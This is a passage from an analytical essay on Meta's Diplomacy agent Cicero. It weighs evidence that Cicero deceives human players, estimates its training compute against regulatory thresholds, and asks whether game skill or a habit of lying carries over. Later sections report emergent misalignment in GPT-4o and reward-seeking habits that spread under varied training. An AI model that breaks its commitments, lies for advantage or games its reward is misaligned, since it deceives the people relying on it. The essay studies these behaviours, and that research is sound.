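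Probably no part of Cicero selected the girlfriend for her effect on the other player's moves, so the remark fails the strict test. It passes the broad one only because Park and colleagues count imitating text among the outcomes that a falsehood can serve. That makes their definition very wide. By their own account it also covers a chatbot that repeats the myth about cracked knuckles and arthritis. (The larger pretence, that Cicero was a person at all, was Meta's choice.)

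### The North Sea

The factual dispute concerns a game that Cicero, playing France, won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. *We need to talk about Cicero* traces the messages. Cicero asks Germany which of them should advance on the North Sea, promises England support there, then tells Germany to move in and remarks that England thinks it has French support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, arguing that a change of mind can't explain it because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before making its deal with England.

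Their argument is strong against a human player but weaker against Cicero, which may have switched to a plan to support England when it wrote the message and then switched back. According to the essay, this is technically possible, but it would be absurd to call such a player honest, because a plan that changes every few seconds hardly counts as an intention.

Cicero may also have planned the betrayal all along while its language model wrote a promise that contradicted the plan. Experts had found such mismatches in a few of its unfiltered messages, and the filter meant to remove them caught 65% of the mismatches in a test that contained only 20.

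The training labels may have made this kind of slip more likely. Meta's network labeled human messages with the sender's plan, using the sender's conversations with everyone. If a person had plotted with Germany and then reassured England, the network could have labeled the false reassurance with the real plan. The language model would have learned from such examples to write friendly promises when given hostile plans. This is speculation, but it would produce the pattern that Park and colleagues found.

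The remark about what England thinks looks most like an admission of planned deception, but the language model's input includes all of Cicero's conversations, so it could report what England had heard without any deception having been planned.

On any of these accounts, England ended up with a false belief that suited Cicero, which is enough for the broad definition if it happens regularly. It was also deception in the strict sense if the filter for strategic value was active and let the promise through because England would rely on it. Finding out would take more than the transcript: either the intents and rejected drafts behind each message, or a rerun of the position with the code that Meta released. One lopsided victory also can't establish Park and colleagues' claim that repeated deception helped Cicero win the game.

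### How Cicero compares with people

In their 24 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure how often Cicero misleads people and whether it does so better than humans do, which hand-picked cases can't show. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four people, with copies of Cicero in the other seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats. Cicero wrote 20,270 of the 27,665 messages.

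Before each round of negotiation, people entered the moves they had in mind. They also marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. For Cicero, the researchers recorded its intents. They then trained a parser, a program that turns messages into moves, on 8,878 hand-annotated passages from earlier games. This let them count two things automatically:

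- **Broken commitment:** a player promises or agrees to make a move, and the move is missing from that player's final orders.
- **Persuasion:** a player suggests a move that was not in the recipient's initial plan, and the move appears in the recipient's final orders.

A player can break a commitment without intending to mislead anyone. The measure counts players who change plans and don't mention it, so it is closer to the broad definition than to the strict one.

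| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. Both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. When the recipient was a person, people broke their word about twice as often per message as Cicero did, and their attempts at persuasion worked about twice as often.

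The conclusion about deception is shaky. In a check of 4,792 messages, experts found 28 lies. The detector caught 20 of them and raised 19 false alarms, so about half of its flags are wrong. It also misses lies about alliances, which people often tell, because it looks only for specific moves. Measuring the rate per message makes Cicero look more honest because it sends so many messages. Dividing the same counts by the number of seats gives nearly equal rates, about 1.3 broken commitments per game for each Cicero and 1.4 for each person.

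People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 of them to Cicero. These lies made up about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to each other. Cicero can't mark its messages this way, so the study has no comparable figure for Cicero's deliberate lies, if it tells any. Some people behaved much as Cicero does. One, playing France, agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy.

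The players suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. But they were bad at spotting lies, so their suspicions are poor evidence of how honest Cicero was. Of the 45 lies that people told one another, the recipients caught five, while suspecting 162 messages in total.

The persuasion figures are more reliable, since the detector was right in 81% of the cases it flagged, but they may still understate how persuasive Cicero was. The players knew that a program was taking part and became good at recognising it. Their identifications scored 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end, on a scale where 1 means finding every Cicero without accusing any person. Some players may have ignored Cicero's proposals, however well put, because they distrusted a machine. The same proposals might have worked more often in Meta's league, where nobody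 knew a program was playing.

Cicero won most of the games anyway. When playing Austria, humans finished with an average of 1.0 supply centres and Cicero with 7.9. To see how much talking contributes, Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between Ciceros in which only three of the seven could send messages. Those three used ordinary language in some games, only messages about moves in others, and random messages from old human games in the rest. Messages about moves helped most, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones, which is well within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

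People are easier to persuade than Cicero is, so games between copies of Cicero can't show that talk is useless against people. But the low persuasion rate fits the evidence from Meta's league that Cicero wins mainly by choosing better moves.

### What is left of premise 1

Cicero's planning is as strong as premise 1 requires. Its bargaining is good enough to arrange joint moves but less persuasive than a person's. It misleads people, at least in the broad sense, but there is no good evidence that it does so better than an ordinary player. But Park and colleagues are right that Cicero left its partners with false beliefs when that suited its plans, even though Meta worked hard to make it honest.

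This most weakens version 3a of the argument, the claim that such a system does harm even within one domain. If the harm is fraud, the system has to be persuasive, and skill at moving armies can't make up for weak persuasion.

Someone still alarmed by Cicero can reply that Meta held it back, and that a less scrupulous team could have built a much better liar with just as little compute. *We need to talk about Cicero* lends this some support by arguing that a player who occasionally deceives will beat one who never does, and that Cicero's success shows roughly how much deceit is best. The second claim doesn't follow, because nothing in Cicero's training adjusted how honest it was based on what wins. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on Cicero, said that it got clearly better results when it was honest.

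Adam Lerer, another member of the team, gave a more revealing reason for abandoning deception. He said that Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying" (quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*). On this account, Cicero's modest record as a liar reflects a lack of ability as well as Meta's scruples. A good liar has to foresee how much trust a lie will lose in later turns, and Cicero has no model of trust. The obvious way to teach it would be self-play in which copies of Cicero talk to each other, but Meta had avoided this because it was expensive. A Cicero that deceived people skilfully would therefore probably have needed considerably more training compute than the one Meta built.

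## How much training compute strategic play needs

Premise 2 is that Cicero, as Meta built it, needed far less training compute than any legal threshold. A more skilful liar would probably have needed more, but the premise doesn't cover that case. Meta never published a total for Cicero's training compute, but it did disclose most of the hardware it used, which is enough for a rough estimate.

### Adding up the parts

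Most of Cicero's training compute went into a model unrelated to Diplomacy. Cicero's language model began as R2C2, which Shuster, Komeili and colleagues had built for chatbots that search the web and described in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (2022). R2C2 learned by repairing deliberately damaged text, using about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general English and 1.5 billion examples from Reddit discussions. The training took about 25 days on 128 Nvidia V100 chips, or 2.8 × 10^8 chip-seconds. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second in the number format that large labs normally use for training. At 30 to 40% of that speed, the run would have used 1.0 to 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

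Counting arithmetic operations provides a check on this estimate. At six operations per parameter per token, that much compute would train a 2.7-billion-parameter model on some 700 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million in each of its 500,000 training steps. Both figures are ordinary for a model of this size. Shuster and colleagues don't state the number format, and Epoch AI says of another model whose format is also unstated that the format could change the estimate by a factor of four. But a slow format would be an odd choice for a run this large.

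Meta then trained R2C2 further on Diplomacy messages, for 100,000 steps on 256 V100s. Brown and colleagues don't say how long this took. Each step of R2C2's original training took 4.3 seconds, and at that pace the further training would have lasted five days and used 4 to 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP. This estimate is probably too high, because it implies twenty or more passes through the 12.9 million messages. One pass takes only about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, even with the longest input the model accepts.

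Cicero also contains many smaller language models, with about 400 million parameters each. Three of them predict orders or intents, and Meta trained each for 250,000 steps on 128 V100s. If the time per step shrinks in proportion to model size, these three add about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The 16 classifiers that filter out nonsense are the same size, but Meta doesn't report their training time. If each had taken as much compute as one of those three, the classifiers would add another 10^22 FLOP. They probably took less, because yes-or-no classification is easier to learn than writing out orders.

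The network behind Cicero's planning is tiny by comparison. Its ten layers, each 224 numbers wide, give it roughly three million parameters. Meta's earlier agent, which played Diplomacy without talking, used a network of nearly the same design. Training that network to imitate people took only about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, judging by the settings in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

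Self-play is the biggest unknown, since Meta doesn't report how long it ran. This network uses about 6 × 10^8 operations to evaluate one position, so self-play would have needed about 17 trillion evaluations to add 10^22 FLOP. At 10,000 evaluations a turn, that is around 100 million games. A search that used more evaluations per turn could reach the same total in perhaps 20 million games. Self-play may therefore be a noticeable part of Cicero's compute, but it probably didn't double it.

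| Part of Cicero | What Meta reported | Rough training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| R2C2 base model | 128 V100s for about 25 days | 1.0–1.4 × 10^22 |
| Further training on messages | 256 V100s, 100,000 steps | up to 0.5 × 10^22 |
| Three models that predict orders or intents | 128 V100s, 250,000 steps each | about 0.2 × 10^22 |
| 16 message classifiers | number and size | unknown, probably below 10^22 |
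| Planning network, imitation | 32 V100s, 400 passes over the data | about 3 × 10^18 |
| Planning network, self-play | method, but no running time | unknown, probably below 10^22 |

A fair estimate for all of Cicero's training is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, with a range of 0.7 to 6 × 10^22. This leaves out abandoned versions and test runs, as estimates of training compute normally do. Epoch AI records later tuning separately from a model's main figure, so under its convention Cicero's main figure would be nearer to 10^22.

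### How far below the thresholds that is

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* mentions that some regulatory frameworks use a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which is lower than the European and American thresholds. The table lists these thresholds alongside Epoch AI's figures for a few well-known models.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Cicero's 2 × 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-G/14, Google's image model of June 2021 | 5.8 × 10^22 | 3 |
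| Low regulatory threshold | 10^23 | 5 |
| PaLM, Google's language model of April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 125 |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 500 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 1,000 |
| Threshold in the rescinded US order | 10^26 | 5,000 |
| Grok 4, xAI's model of July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 25,000 |

Cicero's training compute is well below the European and American thresholds on any plausible estimate. Even at 6 × 10^22 FLOP, it would be about 170 times below the European threshold of 10^25 and 1,700 times below the American threshold of 10^26. The estimates are much closer to the lower thresholds that have been proposed. The top of the range is within a factor of two of 10^23, and the bottom is just under the 10^22 at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would start to monitor training. Premise 2 therefore holds for the European and American thresholds, but using it against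 a stricter proposal requires first settling what counts as Cicero's training.

At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, Cicero's training compute would cost roughly $14,000. Meta must have spent far more on the engineers, researchers and Diplomacy experts who worked on Cicero.

### Language took nearly all of it

Excluding self-play, language models account for more than 99.9% of the estimated training compute. Learning to predict human moves from the board took about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, about one three-millionth of the European threshold.

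Critics of compute limits could fairly say that Cicero's total training compute understates their case. The part that picks strong moves took far less compute to train than the part that writes English, and can play without it. Meta's no-talk agent, Diplodocus, has no language model. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, one version of Diplodocus ranked first among all participants who played at least five games, and another ranked third.

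The same split also gives defenders of the limits some support. Cicero's limited breadth comes from its language models, above all R2C2, which was trained on text about many subjects and took more than half of the estimated compute. The strategic part took little compute and works only on a map of Europe. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a system that has to be strategic about many subjects will need much more compute to learn about those subjects than to learn strategy.

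R2C2 also existed before Cicero used it. A developer who starts from a model that another team has trained and released needs compute only for the further training, which for Cicero's main language model was at most about a quarter of the total.

### Human games, which compute can't replace

Cicero learned from the records of about 125,000 human games, 40,408 of which included messages. Each game has seven players, so if each player spent only an hour per game, the records would represent 875,000 hours of play, or more than 400 years of full-time work. The real figure is probably much higher, since many online games allow a day for each turn.

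For the most part, Meta couldn't have gotten the same skill by using more chips instead, because programs that learn only from each other don't pick up human customs. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy*, even infinite compute and memory may not fix this. For example, copies of a program that learned to talk only by talking to each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

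The tournament also supports this, even though it was played without language. Besides Diplodocus, Meta entered its self-play agent DORA and BRBot, which learned the best reply to an imitation of human play. All the agents used the same network design and nearly the same training settings, and each played 50 games.

| Agent | Use of human games in training | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
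| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a constant pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker pull for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to imitated humans | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

DORA scored just under an equal share, which is 14.3%. The margins of error are three or four points, which is too wide to rank the top three agents but doesn't explain DORA's result. Starting from human play and then training by self-play was not enough either. Meta tried this with another agent, DNVI, whose play became less human as training went on. Against a mixed field of programs, DNVI scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

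A cap on training compute doesn't restrict access to the game records used to train Cicero, which supports the critics' case. But a team without those records could not have built Cicero with any amount of compute, and few kinds of human bargaining produce 40,000 complete records with the moves, the conversations and an exact final score.

### An exact simulator and a good deal of handiwork

Diplomacy has no dice, so a simple program can work out the result of each turn from the players' orders and score the finished game by counting supply centres. Self-play can therefore produce as many correctly scored games as the available chips allow, without waiting for people or damaging anything.

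Each position in the game also takes little data to describe. Meta encodes each of 81 locations as 38 numbers, which record details such as who owns it and whether an army is there, and adds the recent orders and a few facts about the season and the players. A network with three million parameters can handle this input. The rules treat all seven players alike, so Meta could shuffle the country labels during training and turn one recorded position into thousands of equivalent ones. A model that had to learn from raw text what a fleet is, or that France and Turkey obey the same rules, would have needed far more examples.

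People supplied further knowledge directly, which a count of operations doesn't include. Diplomacy experts labelled more than 3,000 messages as sensible or not, and Meta used the labels to tune and test the filters. The experts also wrote example opening messages for Cicero to imitate in style, and judges preferred the results in 73% of 121 comparisons. When Meta noticed that the top 5% of players sent almost two and a half times as many messages as the average, it added rules that made Cicero write more often, such as trying to contact every player at the start of each turn in the first two game-years.

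Connecting a small language model to other systems can work outside games too. Shuster and colleagues connected R2C2 to a search engine and asked it about 100 topics in the news in January 2022. Its answers contained false information 42% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 65 times as many parameters. The test favoured R2C2 because GPT-3 couldn't look anything up, and GPT-3's answers were still slightly more likely to contain something true. But R2C2 is a fair example of a model trained with little compute that relies on another system for an ability it would otherwise have to learn. The search engine took many years and a lot of engineering to build, and counts of R2C2's training compute don't include that work either.

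### Thinking during the game

Cicero also uses a lot of compute after training. For the league games, Meta ran it on seven machines, each with 80 processor cores and eight V100 GPUs. Six machines each handled the conversation with one opponent, and the seventh kept the orders up to date, so Cicero used 56 V100s to play as one player. Each message took 10 to 30 seconds to generate.

Simulated games without dialogue give an idea of what this buys. Brown and colleagues pitted one agent against six that imitate people and coordinate their moves:

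| Lone agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitates people, no looking ahead | 13% |
| Self-play network, no looking ahead | 20% |
| Looks one turn ahead, judging positions by what it learned from human games | 45% |
| Looks one turn ahead, judging positions by what it learned from self-play | 55% |

Searching one turn ahead during play more than triples the imitator's score. Self-play training adds seven points without the search and ten with it, so in this setting a modest search raises the score much more than the extra training does. A rule that counts only training compute does not account for the gain from search.

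If the chips ran at a tenth of their top speed, all 72 hours of league play still took only about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1% of the training estimate. At that speed, eight V100s working for 20 seconds on a message do 2 × 10^15 operations, roughly 400 times the 5 × 10^12 or so needed for one pass of the language model over a full-length input.

That matters for version 3a of the argument, because a system that takes little compute to train can still take a lot to run at scale. Version 3a imagines a program swindling people in a hundred thousand conversations at once. At Cicero's pace, with one eight-V100 machine per conversation, this would take 800,000 V100s. If the program replied only every ten minutes, each machine could handle thirty conversations, but the program would still need about 27,000 V100s. Newer chips are much faster, and a stripped-down system could skip most of the planning, though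 it would then be a different system from Cicero.

### Which games are cheap

How far self-play can get on its own depends on whether players need one another's help. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, self-play converges in principle on a strategy that won't lose on average against any opponent. The program doesn't need a model of human behavior, because people's mistakes only help it.

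Pluribus, the program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, reached superhuman strength in six-player poker through self-play from scratch, even though the game should be harder without the mathematical guarantee that applies to two players. Brown and colleagues suggest that this worked because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate. Hanabi, by contrast, is a card game in which the players form a single team and give each other hints. Programs that learn it purely by self-play tend to do badly with human partners because they have settled on a private code.

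Low compute is least surprising where the strategy is purely adversarial and the rules are exact. Diplomacy is an intermediate case. Its tactics can be simulated exactly, but its alliances depend on human customs, so Meta had to rely on human records for that part of the game. The behaviour that worries people about Meta's Cicero, winning someone's trust and then exploiting it, depends on those alliances. Pluribus learned to bluff extremely well in poker without human examples, but a poker bluff doesn't require anyone's cooperation.

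### What talking in self-play would cost

No simulator exists for how a person reacts to a message. The nearest substitute is self-play in which copies of the system send each other messages, with the human records used to keep their English recognisable. Meta skipped this because it would take too much compute, and the figures above allow a rough guess at how much it would take.

Seven copies of Cicero would send about 900 messages a game at its usual rate. Suppose training took a million such games, and each message needed only one pass of the language model, plus about three times as much compute to learn from it. The total would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly equal to Cicero's own compute. With the full planning and filtering that Cicero used against people, the total would be nearly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a hundred times Cicero's own compute. That is above the caps in both draft treaties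 but below the European threshold.

Both the million games and the speed of the chips are guesses, and a clever team would look for shortcuts that fall between the two extremes. But the gap between them matters to the claim that a less scrupulous Meta could have trained a master manipulator with the compute it used for Cicero. That claim is true only if the low end of the range is enough, and nobody has yet shown that it is.

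## Whether skill in one game carries over to general agency

Even if Cicero had learned to manipulate people well, it would still be a Diplomacy program unless that skill also worked outside the game. According to version 3b of the argument, the skill would carry over, and a system trained like Cicero would start to acquire general agency.

Skill, disposition and recipe might each carry over from a game to other activities, and people who argue about Cicero often confuse the three. Skill carries over if the system does well at tasks outside its training. Disposition carries over if a tendency, such as misleading others, appears in new situations. A recipe, meaning the system's design, carries over if a team can rebuild it for another domain with new data and new training. Version 3b needs skill or disposition to carry over. If only the recipe does, the result is more narrow systems, which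 matters more for version 3a.

Cicero has very little skill or disposition that could transfer to other tasks. General language models trained on games get better at other things, but most of the gain seems to come from the general model the researchers started with.

### Cicero on a new map and in a salary negotiation

One way to test whether Cicero's skill carries over is to ask which of its parts would still work if the task changed. A small change would be a new map of Europe, with some regions split and some supply centres moved. A large one would be a salary negotiation, in which Cicero bargains with an employer for a job applicant over pay, holidays and a start date. Most of the answers can be worked out from Cicero's design.

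| Part of Cicero | New map | Salary negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| R2C2, the general language model | Keep | Keep |
| Message writer, tuned on Diplomacy chat | Retrain on the new places and moves | Replace, using talks about pay |
| Anchor policy | Retrain on human games on the new map | Replace, using records of how people bargain over pay |
| Self-play network and value function | Retrain by self-play | Replace, with no simulator to train in |
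| Message filters | Retrain most of them | Replace |
| Planning formula | Keep | Keep, if someone can list and score the options |
| Program that applies the rules | Edit the borders | No equivalent |

The planning network would fail on the new map because it doesn't take a map as input. Earlier Diplomacy programs had a list of neighbouring regions built into their networks. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) dropped this list when they built DORA, Meta's self-play agent, and Cicero's planning network has much the same design. Such a network has to learn from its training games that Burgundy borders Munich. If a new map separated the two, it would still plan as if they were adjacent.

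Self-play could adapt the planning network to a new map without human help, but the anchor policy would need people to play on that map first. Marcus and Davis's guess of another 125,000 games is probably too high. People form alliances and talk about them in much the same way whatever the borders are, so fewer games might be enough to adapt the old networks.

Nothing that Cicero learned from Diplomacy carries over to the salary negotiation. Only R2C2 and the planning formula do, since neither came from the game.

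### The same board with different players

Skill at Diplomacy doesn't even carry over reliably from one group of Diplomacy players to another. DORA first played a two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and nearly all the rules and can give a player more than 10^20 possible sets of orders in a turn. It was clearly superhuman at this version. Over 26 games against top human players, it averaged a score of 78% after a statistical correction for luck, and it won all 13 of its games as Austria.

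The team then trained another DORA from scratch for the seven-player game without talk and tested it against SearchBot, a strong program that had learned from human games. An equal share among seven players is 14.3%.

| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA, from another training run | 7.5% |
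| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

Each program did badly with players it hadn't trained with, even in the last two rows, where those players differed only in the random numbers used during training. A support order does nothing unless it exactly matches another player's move, so players who want to cooperate need a shared habit about who attacks and who supports. Each population develops its own habits, and a newcomer with different ones can't find partners. SearchBot is only a stand-in for people, but DORA also scored below an equal share in Meta's later tournament with human players.

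Even in the two-player game, a program trained only to beat DORA won about 90% of its games against it. A system can thus be better than any human at a game while its results still depend heavily on its opponents. Facing a different set of Diplomacy players is a much smaller change than going from Diplomacy to running a business.

A defender of version 3b can reply that DORA is the wrong kind of system to test. Its networks are small and represent only the board, whereas a language model already has much information about the world and might connect what it learns in a game to something outside the game.

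### Language models that train on games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained general language models of four to eight billion parameters by self-play on three small text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with very few cards) and a trading game in which each player values the goods differently. The model wrote out its reasoning, chose a move, and was rewarded only for the result of the game. The researchers then tested it on eight sets of exam questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 34.0% before the games and 44.5% after them, although the training included no exam questions. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Cicero, whose makers wanted to win the game itself.

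Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *Play to Generalize* with a model that can take in pictures. They trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the arcade game Snake and on a puzzle about rotated objects. Its average rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on visual mathematics problems and from 44.8% to 57.1% on geometry. Its combined score on seven Atari games that it had not trained on rose from 1,253 to 2,251, though 700 of the extra points came from Ms. Pacman, and its score at Breakout fell from nine to zero.

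Later work has also found gains beyond the games used in training. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that after Qwen3-4B-Base learned from the results of searching through possible moves, its win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45% and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. *Stratagem* (2026) found that training on several games produced better results than training on one in six of nine tests.

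So the defenders of version 3b are right that playing games can improve a model at things other than games. But their argument also depends on the improvement coming from the game, because a general model that was already capable is not evidence about what a narrow system can become.

### How much the game contributes

The content of the game matters to some extent. When Liu and colleagues' model trained against opponents that moved at random, its performance collapsed instead of improving. Xie and colleagues trained a model on Snake with random moves marked as correct, and its average over three groups of tests rose only from 49.1% to 49.4%. With the right moves marked, it reached 62.3%, so not just any training would have produced that gain.

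The starting model matters more. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training on the same three games raised the scores of the two Qwen3 base models by about 10 points each, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 2.0, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 already trained heavily on reasoning by 1.4.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful check in *GameSmith*. They had a large model, Qwen3-32B, play the three SPIRAL games against itself, and trained smaller models to reproduce its reasoning and moves. For comparison, they trained other copies of the smaller models on the same amount of the large model's reasoning about ordinary logic, tracking and mathematics problems. They also wrote many new games with the help of a language model. The table gives average scores over 13 tests.

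| Starting model | No extra training | Three SPIRAL games | Ordinary problems | New and old games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 42.7 | 53.7 | 47.9 |

Training on the SPIRAL games improved three of the four models about as much as training on ordinary problems did. The fourth, Mistral-Nemo, gained nothing from the games but more than ten points from ordinary problems. Self-play on the games, the part of the training that most resembles how Cicero's planner was trained, added another 0.2 to 1.9 points.

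Another of Li and colleagues' comparisons suggests what the models were learning. When they kept the games and the moves but removed the large model's written reasoning, Qwen3-4B-Base dropped from 45.5% to 28.8%. Seeing problems worked through in words helped with other tasks, while learning which moves to play did not. About a thousand examples were enough for nearly all of the gain. That is very little material for learning new mathematics, but probably enough for a model to learn to use abilities it already has.

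In SPIRAL, too, some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer in the required form. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program making random moves won 24.5%. Since the model did worse than random play, it probably had not learned that form. After training on all three games it averaged 59.5% over six games, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% without the game training.

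In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the instructions supplied some of the mathematics. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote advice for playing Snake, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. Training on Snake raised the mathematics score by 1.7 points with this advice, but by only 0.3 points without it. Geometry still improved by more than five points without the advice, so the game itself contributed something there.

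*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that many surprising results of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, appear only where the starting model can already do the task given several attempts. Qwen2.5 meets this condition in mathematics, partly because its training data seems to have included some of the test questions, but Llama 3.1 does not. This explanation is incomplete, since models trained by reward for long enough on varied problems sometimes solve ones that the original model never solved in any number of attempts. But it is consistent with the Llama model's small gains in SPIRAL.

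The starting models also account for nearly all of the training compute. Alibaba reports training the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, Qwen3-4B-Base took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, over 40 times Cicero's total. Qwen3-8B-Base took about 1.8 × 10^24, which is above the cap in both draft treaties. Liu and colleagues used eight H100 chips for the games, which would have added only about half a percent to the smaller model's total even if they had run at top speed for a full week. Transfer from games therefore takes little extra compute for a developer who already has a general model, but nobody has shown it in a system that started as small and specialised as Cicero's planner.

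None of these experiments tested for general agency. Exam questions and short games provide evidence about competence in many domains, the first of the five marks, and a little about coping with the unfamiliar. They take minutes, so they can't show whether a model sticks to a plan for weeks, and they include no resources for it to gain.

### Whether a bad habit spreads

A disposition could carry over from a game even if skill does not. A program that learned to lie in one game might lie in every conversation, though clumsily. It would then be hard to trust, which is a problem even if the program is not very capable.

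Cicero has no such general tendency. The two steps that lead it to mislead people, replanning and discarding drafts that give away its attack, both need a board and a set of orders. Outside Diplomacy, the planner has nothing to plan, and the language model would mostly keep producing Diplomacy chat.

In general models, by contrast, training on one narrow task can change behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave people, or gave advice that could get the user hurt. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of open questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

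Their control experiments matter most for Cicero. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the model must have been picking up on what the code implied about the assistant. A likely explanation is that GPT-4o had learned from ordinary text what sort of person slips bad code to somebody who trusts them, and that the extra training made it act more like that person on every subject.

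A narrow system can't generalize in this way, because it has no such person to imitate and handles no other subjects where it could act like one. Cicero's planning network could learn that betraying Austria in the autumn helps it win, but it can't represent treachery as a general trait. R2C2 is a less clear case because its training was more general. If Meta had rewarded it for lies that won games, some of the habit might have carried over to other conversations.

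Reinforcement learning can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a learner that repeats each behaviour in proportion to its reward, the simplest form is

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

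Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a bargaining game contain a lie, and those attempts earn 0.6 on average while the rest earn 0.5. The overall average is then 0.52. The covariance between lying and score is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.52) = 0.016, and dividing it by 0.52 gives 0.031, the increase in the share of attempts with a lie. After one round of training, that share rises from 20% to about 23%, even though the scorer never checks for lies. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports this pattern in a simulation with a fixed list of actions, where traits that tended to go with good actions spread and those that tended to go with bad ones became rarer.

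Whether the lying then stays inside the game depends partly on what else the model trains on. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, where a model works out what the scorer rewards and does that. The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a mathematical toy model, in which even a very rare habit of reasoning about reward comes to dominate if the training is varied enough.

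Rough arithmetic shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose each of 100 training rounds raises the odds of a successful habit by 10%. Suppose also that a trick that works in only one game, such as a particular opening, starts out a thousand times more likely than the general habit of working out what the scorer rewards. If all 100 rounds use the same game, both habits grow equally and the trick stays a thousand times more likely. If the rounds are split evenly among ten games, each game's trick grows for only ten rounds, by a factor of 2.6. The general habit grows for all 100, by a factor of nearly 14,000, and ends up about five times more likely than any one trick.

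If this is right, training on a single game is close to the worst way to produce a general schemer. A program that only plays Diplomacy on one map can do as well by learning tricks specific to Burgundy and Belgium as by learning any broader approach, and the tricks are easier to find. Cicero's planner trained this way.

However, the same prediction also gives critics of compute limits an argument. It compares runs of equal size, so two developers could use the same amount of compute and end up with models of very different character, and a limit on compute would not distinguish between them. Varied training games are also becoming easier to produce. Li and colleagues used a language model to write 26 new games, which brought their collection to 29 families and 336 variants. If version 3b is right, a general model trained on hundreds of bargaining games is therefore much more worrying than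 another Cicero.

It is still unclear how far the prediction applies to deception. A habit of lying spreads only if lying is rewarded in most of the environments, and in many tasks it isn't. A model that seeks reward might lie only where nobody checks. Liu and colleagues' games would be useful for studying this, since poker rewards bluffing and their trading game rewards hiding what one wants. They tested their models' reasoning and play, but not whether the models had become less honest outside the games.

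### What Cicero's recipe needs

Someone could also rebuild Cicero for another activity instead of hoping that its skill would spread. The recipe needs four things from the new domain:

- A simulator, so that copies of the program can practise against each other.
- A score, so that the value function has something to predict.
- Records of human behaviour, for the anchor policy and the messages.
- A language for actions, meaning a fixed way to write down moves, so that each message can be tied to a plan.

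Few activities outside games have all four. The table's sorting is rough, and a specialist in one of these fields might move an entry up or down.

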